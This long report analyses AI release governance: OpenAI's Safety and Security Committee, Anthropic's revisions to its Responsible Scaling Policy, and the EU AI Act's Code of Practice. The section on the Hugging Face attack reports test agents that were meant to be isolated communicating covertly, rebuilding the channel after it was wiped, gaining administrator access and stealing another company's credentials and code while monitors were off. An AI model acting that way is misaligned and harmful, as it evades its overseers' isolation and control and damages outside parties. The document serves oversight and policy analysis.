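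The post makes a safety review compulsory between stages, but almost anyone at the company could do it. OpenAI could fix this by listing which decisions must go to the group and stating that it will hold the model until the group has recorded its view. Both staff and anyone investigating later would then know when staff had skipped a step.

### A proposal for shared limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all AI developers should have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond an agreed level of ability. The first threshold would focus on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let careful developers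 wait without falling behind.

Shared limits would require a rival with weaker safeguards to strengthen them, whereas the 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its own in response. But shared limits would work only if someone can tell when a developer has crossed one and do something about it.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The measure has serious weaknesses. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which may be why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. OpenAI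 calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

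## The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group but, on paper, not the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. They can hold back a model even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on this power in October 2025 before they let OpenAI restructure. By May 2026 the committee had formally asked for two delays, but OpenAI has not said which models they affected.

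### From advice to a power to delay

When OpenAI set up the committee on 28 May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees were also members. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman took on this role weeks after dismantling OpenAI's AI safety team. He could help write advice about his own decisions and then, as a director, help decide whether to accept it.

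OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to the committee. Altman was still a member then but left in September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Kolter would chair an independent committee with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

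OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model alone or needed the support of the other directors, who included Altman. OpenAI also promised a new framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* still lacks such criteria for refusals and alignment, so the committee probably has to rely heavily on its own judgement.

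### A foundation above the company

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the committee with little to oversee. A for-profit company would run the business, while the nonprofit would turn to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI revised the plan and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

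The business now belongs to OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The foundation received about 26% of it, a share then worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation also holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and let it remove them.

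Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains. This takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes against removal, they would need about 90% of the remaining shares. They cannot remove the foundation's directors, so they cannot remove anyone from the committee.

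The company and the foundation share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In ordinary business decisions, the company's directors can balance this mission against profit. But on safety and security, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires them to "consider only the Mission" and ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Committee members have the same duty.

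It would be hard to prove that a director had broken this rule. A director who wants an early launch can argue, without mentioning profit, that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful developers and that humanity will be safer if OpenAI reaches AGI first. That argument may be sincere, and even correct, but it allows nearly any commercial reason for a launch to count as one based on the mission.

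The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish, partly counters this argument. In it, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and concludes that it is not legally binding.

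### The committee's powers

The agreement with the California Attorney General has the most detailed public wording on what the committee may do:

| Subject | Operative words | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Safety processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment" | Which events the company must report |
| Approval | "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" | What the earlier practice was |
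| Mitigation | "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | Whether the committee can also halt training or tests |
| The company's own limits | The power applies even where "risk thresholds would otherwise permit release" | How much evidence the committee needs |
| Changes to these powers | The foundation must give the attorney general "advance notice" | Whether the attorney general could block a change |

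The agreement seems to give the committee both a right of approval over releases and a power to halt them, which lead to opposite results when the committee has not acted. If OpenAI planned to launch a model on a Friday and the members could not meet until Monday, the launch would have to wait under the right of approval but could go ahead under the power to halt.

Two unpublished documents probably settle the question. In one, a resolution of 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority. The other, a contract between the foundation and the company, creates the approval right. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general but did not have to publish it. The approval right covers only company actions that relate to "safety and security", so the meaning of that phrase is just as important. Kolter seems to read it broadly. *The professor leading OpenAI's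 safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes him as including the effects of chatbots on mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

The agreement is also enforceable in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could act against the committee if it allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Committee members could therefore face legal trouble for staying silent, which gives them a reason to look closely at a risky model.

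An attorney general would first have to find out about the problem. Foundation directors must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. Neither side publishes what they discuss. OpenAI's relations with the state have since deteriorated, and California has sued the company over its safety record, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

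### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say whether the committee had ever used them, because its proceedings were confidential. He said more six months later, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to a passage of the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back.

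Kolter's court testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, although he had an interest in showing that his committee was effective. His account leaves out the models, the dates, the length of the delays and the reasons for them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed anything before releasing the models. Both requests came before the trial in May 2026, so neither can explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that September.

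Kolter said that the committee "requested" the delays, although it has the authority to require them. The distinction matters little in practice if the company always agrees. A delay that the company strongly opposed, for example when a rival was about to launch, would be a harder test of the committee's authority, but no such case is publicly known.

The delays caused by requests for information may matter more than the two formal ones. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide in a similar way. A request for more data is easier to defend because the reviewer does not have to claim that the product is dangerous. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the company normally waits for the committee before it releases a model, but if this is only a custom, the company could quickly drop it.

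Two formal requests do not show whether the committee is strict. When Kolter testified, it had held the power to delay releases for about 20 months, and OpenAI had launched many models in that time. The committee may have been lenient, but staff may also have fixed problems before submitting a model because they expected questions, much as senators drop provisions they expect to fail under the Byrd rule.

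### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused serious harm before anyone had decided to release the models behind it. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline based on reports by OpenAI and others:

- **12 May:** Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began exchanging messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.
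- **27 June:** OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and wiped the message board in the process.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents soon found another way to communicate.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. They carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied private code.
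- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

The committee's remit almost certainly covered these events. The committee oversees safety and security in "model development" as well as deployment, and testing an unreleased model is part of development. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped the test. The agreement lets the committee require mitigation measures, which could include pausing a test, but the strongest measure listed is halting a release, so the company could argue that the committee had no power to halt a test. That argument would probably fail if the unpublished contract applies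 the approval right to tests.

Even with clear power to stop the test, the committee would have needed to know about the problem. The briefings OpenAI described in 2024 covered planned releases and models already in use. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. But if executives don't tell the directors about an incident, his right to information does not help him.

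It is not publicly known what the committee heard before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents were responsible, so nobody could have told the committee this in time to stop them. But the company could have told it about the suspicious activity on 27 June or the server crash on 4 July. Either warning would have come at least several days before the attack.

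The committee might not have acted on the warning, since OpenAI's responders knew more about the systems than any director did and still let the test continue. A better protection would have been a rule that such a test stops automatically after an unexplained breach of isolation and restarts only when someone outside the test team approves. The committee could have required this rule in advance and checked that staff followed it, without judging each alert itself.

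After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. This gave the directors a direct role, but they were also supervising an inquiry into practices they were already responsible for overseeing. Asking the committee to publish what it had known, and when, would have made the inquiry more credible.

In November 2026 OpenAI described the committee as overseeing the company's judgements about whether protections are sufficient during research, staff use and public release. This addresses part of the gap because it includes models not yet available to the public. But the committee can oversee a process without approving each step, and OpenAI has not said that staff must wait for the committee's approval before using a model.

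### Part-time reviewers and overlapping boards

Critics doubt that the committee can make full use of its powers. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that all the committee's members were part-time directors and that there was no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly to give out grants, and still had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

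The committee therefore probably depends on the company's employees for most of its evidence. Members can ask good questions about a report, and Kolter's testimony suggests they do. But without staff, they can't easily notice what the report leaves out or run their own tests.

The restructuring agreement requires the company to provide the staff, technology and other resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the foundation's board decides. For example, the company cannot refuse a reasonable request for five engineers to support the committee. If the committee really has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the foundation has not asked for any.

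The critics attribute this partly to who sits on the two boards. At the beginning of September, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Altman was one of the nine, and Taylor chaired both boards. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, a committee member whose company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer.

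Under this arrangement, nearly the same people run the company and decide whether its reviewers need more help. The foundation's board could also narrow the committee's authority, although it would have to warn California first and might breach the agreement. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony weakens this criticism by suggesting that a nonprofit committee did delay some releases.

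The critics also worry that the committee could be less willing to slow down because the foundation will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. A financial interest can affect members' judgement even if they don't consciously consider it when making safety decisions.

OpenAI has answered only some of these points. Route Fifty reported that, when the agreements came out, OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would protect the foundation's independence. The agreements do require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. One of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer, an odd choice for teaching directors to be independent of the company.

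Asked at the Musk trial whether the foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A foundation does not need its own research laboratory to supervise one, so this is a reasonable description of who does the technical work. But it also suggests that Taylor, the chair of both boards, did not think supervision needed its own staff.

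### The first-year deadlines

The agreements also required that, within a year of the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation have a second director who served only on its board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He is a former head of alignment research at OpenAI and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

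Delaware and California described the requirement slightly differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation needed at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. Christiano clearly meets that requirement. The California text refers to a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the foundation's board in October 2025. Insisting on this reading would be strange, because an outsider does at least as much for the foundation's independence as an existing director who gives up a company seat.

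If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, two of the committee's five members are now independent of the company's board. The other three could outvote them if the committee decides by majority. Christiano does not solve the problem of limited time either, because he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. In his work for the center, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

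Christiano brings technical knowledge and a willingness to disagree with the company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. The foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

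Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way because they have not seen any of its decisions with a date and a reason. They know its members, some of its powers and one short passage of testimony.

The company's first annual report on its mission could fill this gap. The agreement requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress. None had appeared by early September 2026, and the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 10 November did not include one, although OpenAI could have published it elsewhere. It is uncertain whether the company met this requirement by the first anniversary of the restructuring.

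The agreement also doesn't require the report to cover the committee. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in it when and how the committee delayed models, what resources the committee has and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could disclose most of this without revealing technical secrets. For each delay, it would only need to name the model, give the dates and say which safeguard the committee wanted improved.

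## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other large developer had one. Until February 2026 the policy included a pledge not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with narrower ones that depend largely on what competitors do. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to make the change.

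### How the earlier versions worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. From October 2024, a review ran roughly as follows:

1. Staff did a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold. Six months of accumulated improvements also called for one.
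2. They tested the model against capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. They had to argue positively that the model was well short of each threshold.
3. They put the results in a Capability Report. Other staff could challenge it, and Anthropic sought advice from outside experts.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the model might have reached a threshold.
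5. If it had, the model needed stronger protections against misuse and theft. Staff described these in a Safeguards Report, and the two executives decided whether they were good enough.
6. Before going ahead with a release, the executives sent their decision and the reports to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

If the protections fell short, Anthropic had to restrict the model's release and further training. It could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model or stop training more capable ones.

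The two sign-offs were mandatory, but both came from company insiders. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Kaplan held about 242 million shares in September 2026, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about 245 million. At the closing price on 30 November, each holding was worth more than $25 billion.

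Anthropic has admitted to several small breaches of the first version of the policy. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, because Anthropic thought frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. That was a sensible reason, but it still meant the company relaxed a rule soon after breaking it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

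The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who has worked in global health. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's setup is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Its portion of the board seats grew in stages and is now a majority.

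NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust also has no general power to stop a release. If the trustees learned on Monday of a dangerous launch planned for Thursday, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, but the new directors would have to act before Thursday. The power to replace directors is better suited to changing how the company behaves over several years.

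The trust's power is also limited. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a separate company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

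Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no role in release decisions, whereas OpenAI's agreement with California gives OpenAI's equivalent committee a right of approval.

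### What changed in version 3

Anthropic has amended version 3.0 four times. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Restrict release and further training | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Written assessment | Reports on the model under review | A Risk Report every three to six months on all released models and some internal ones |
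| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus the board and trust if the argument relies heavily on the risk from other developers |
| When the board and trust are told | Before a release goes ahead | After the executives approve a Risk Report |
| Outside review | Expert advice, and a roughly annual check on procedure | The same kind of annual check, and a full review of a Risk Report in some cases |
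| Who can amend the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

The Risk Reports cover more than the old reports did, since Anthropic must now discuss whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic would find it hard to conceal that a report was misleading, because it must share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

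But a Risk Report is a weaker check on a model's release than a report on that model completed beforehand. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each launch, so a model can be on sale for months before a full report covers it. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the board or trust to approve it.

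The trust gained some power. The board and trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers already create similar risks. This is the closest the trust comes to a veto, but its approval applies to a periodic report, and the policy does not specify who decides when the argument about other developers is important enough to require that approval.

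In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The reviewers get a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly, but Anthropic does not have to accept what they say or wait for them before releasing the model.

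Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its own safety work, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One target was to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic met it on 6 October, almost three months early. Setting such targets can evidently motivate safety work, but missing one would not delay a release.

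### The condition about a lead

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then match their overall protection.

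Both duties depend on strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If it thought there was a 70% chance that it was a year ahead of everyone else, that probably wouldn't be "clear evidence", so it would not have to delay. Doubt about competitors therefore counts in favour of going ahead, whereas under the old policy doubt about whether a model was safe counted against going ahead.

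A highly capable model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly have helped to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

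On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

The two statements are compatible, but together they limit what the determination requires. If Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable, it does not trigger the mandatory outside review. The duty to delay covers models that Anthropic will develop "imminently", so it could apply sooner, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead. Amodei said later that month that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the duty to delay will almost never apply.

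### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic argues that the overall risk from AI depends on what all developers do, and that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will determine how fast AI advances. The careful developer would also lose access to the advanced models it needs for safety research, along with some of its influence over laws and industry standards.

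A careful developer that keeps its promise to pause could make the world less safe. Suppose its models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's carry a 5% chance. The pause lowers the total from about 6% to 5% at best. But if the careful developer's customers and researchers then move to the rival, which expands faster and takes more risks, the rival's 5% might rise to 7%, which is higher than the total before the pause.

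Anthropic also made the change because it struggled to specify, years in advance, exactly which tests and protections a future model would need. Version 3 instead describes the kind of safety argument that all developers should be able to make. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether developers have met it. Admitting this in advance is arguably more honest than keeping a strict promise until the company has to break it.

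Anthropic's argument is weakest on how strongly rivals would respond to a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it had no example of a careful developer's pause making others more dangerous. A pause might instead put pressure on rivals or persuade a government to act. The length of the pause also matters, since a few weeks would only slightly reduce the access to advanced models that Anthropic wants for its safety research.

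Anthropic has since paused on its own for a short time. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial, and that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise cannot show that the delay cost Anthropic little, and a year-long pause would be a much harder test, but investors did not treat this delay as a disaster.

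### The case against a rule its author can rewrite

Critics object more to the timing of the change than to the reasoning behind it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy's limits as unconditional, and could have said otherwise if it had always meant to follow them only when other developers did the same. Nathan Calvin of Encode included the loss of the pledge in a list of complaints about the company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

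A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 goes further by removing the general duty to pause, so Anthropic must pause only in certain cases.

Two amendments came just as a rule was about to matter:

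- On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for more dangerous models. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the relatively few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk.
- On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, without waiting for the threshold to require one.

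Neither sequence proves that Anthropic changed a rule to avoid following it. Companies look hardest at a rule when they are about to apply it, and often discover its faults then. Anthropic also revised the AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and still announced in November that it had met the threshold. It could have avoided that announcement by raising the threshold again.

The objection holds even if Anthropic acted in good faith each time. Outsiders cannot rely on today's policy to predict what the company will do with next year's model, because the company may have changed the policy by then. Competitors cannot rely on it either, which makes it harder for them to promise restraint in return.

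### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back a general release and gave access to selected organisations, which would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier and called for the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the release. Anthropic published a detailed account of the model's tests and behaviour, but it does not appear to have published a dated record of approval by the officer or the chief executive. It is also unclear what the board and trust were told before the launch. Version 3.2, which followed three weeks later, gave the trust the right to regular briefings and the power to request an outside review.

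The policy almost certainly did not set the limits on access. It has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and for automated research. It has no threshold for helping people attack computer networks, although OpenAI's framework has one. Anthropic did not present the restriction as something its policy required, and judged separately that a general release would be too dangerous.

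That judgement may well have been better than the policy. Amodei later cited the delay of Mythos as an example of Anthropic putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will hold back a valuable model even when no rule requires it. But because no rule required the delay, Anthropic could also have opened the model to everyone a week later without breaking the policy or overriding a reviewer.

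### Amendment rules that could answer the critics

Anthropic could keep the right to change its policy but slow down any change that weakens it. At present it must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any advance notice. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board can approve it without the trust's consent.

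If any change that weakened the policy had required 90 days' notice, the narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, well after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to protect the model against insiders, find a temporary substitute or delay the release. Under the same rule, version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 May 2026, so version 2.2 would still have governed Mythos Preview in April. Version 2.2 had no cybersecurity threshold, but the old pledge would have applied if the model had reached one of its other thresholds.

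Requiring notice of policy changes would not by itself stop a determined company, which could announce a weaker rule early and schedule the launch for day 91, just after the notice period ends. A delayed-effect rule would prevent this by keeping each model under the policy in force when its training began. Anthropic could still weaken its policy for later models, but not for a model whose test results it had already seen.

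The trust's consent would add an outside judgement. The trustees have no financial stake in a launch, and since April they have had to approve the choice of outside reviewers. They would need enough technical help to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or makes a concession. The founders and employees might still be able to overrule the trustees, but they would have to do so openly, as shareholders of a public company.

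All of these rules could keep a misplaced threshold in force for months by slowing amendments. Anthropic could therefore let stricter rules take effect at once and allow urgent relaxations if the trust agreed. Someone would also have to decide which changes count as weakening the policy. Anthropic described its April revision of the AI research threshold as mostly a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes". The trust would be a better judge of whether a change weakens the policy than the executives who propose it.

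UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep humans in control of model development. CEO Dario Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 of the policy does not include this wait. If Anthropic adds it under the current amendment rule, the board could remove it on the day a new model finishes training, needing only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

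## The European Union's rules for releasing general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and companies can't rewrite it the way Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but they don't need a licence to release a model. Most follow a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable and then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body) that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules and demand that they withdraw a model.

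### Which models pose systemic risk

A risk is systemic under the Act if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The Act presumes that they apply if the model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

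Developers plan the amount of computation before training starts, so they usually know early whether the rules will apply. The European Commission expects them to notify it once they know they are developing a model that the rules cover.

Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four main duties, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks. They must reduce risks from developing or using a model as well as from releasing it, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*.

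Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much or require anyone to approve a release. The Code of Practice contains the rule that comes closest to blocking a release.

### The Code's path to release

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out roughly this sequence:

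1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office a copy within five business days of approval.
2. It identifies the model's risks. Every developer must consider attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to democratic processes.
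3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen and estimating its likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or just a label such as "moderate". The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which should discourage rushed tests.
4. It compares the results with the criteria in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer also adds a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or users get round the safeguards.
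5. It decides whether to go ahead. If the risk is too high, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

At the last step, signatories "will only proceed with" development, release or use "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This wording does not specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the preceding measure gives that task to the signatories, and the AI Office has no vote in the decision.

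The rule is binding on substance and covers development and staff use as well as release. But the Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes. At earlier stages, developers can run lighter, automated tests at points they choose, such as when a new group of users gets access. A company could therefore let its staff use a model for months before the full assessment. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that some internal uses, including those essential to providing a product or service to others, count as placing a model on the market.

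### Who is responsible inside the company

Signatories must "clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at every level of the organisation. Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. Executives such as the head of research manage the risks from their own work. A different executive monitors them, and "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may create systemic risk. An internal auditor or someone similar checks whether the system works.

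This separation could help with the problem Boeing had, where people who worked on a product also had to judge it. But the Code does not require any of these people's approval before release. The developer must describe how it decided, and could truthfully write that the chief executive decided against the monitoring executive's advice.

### Who has signed

Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the Code's signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, while Meta refused to sign the Code at all. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the chapter's requirements.

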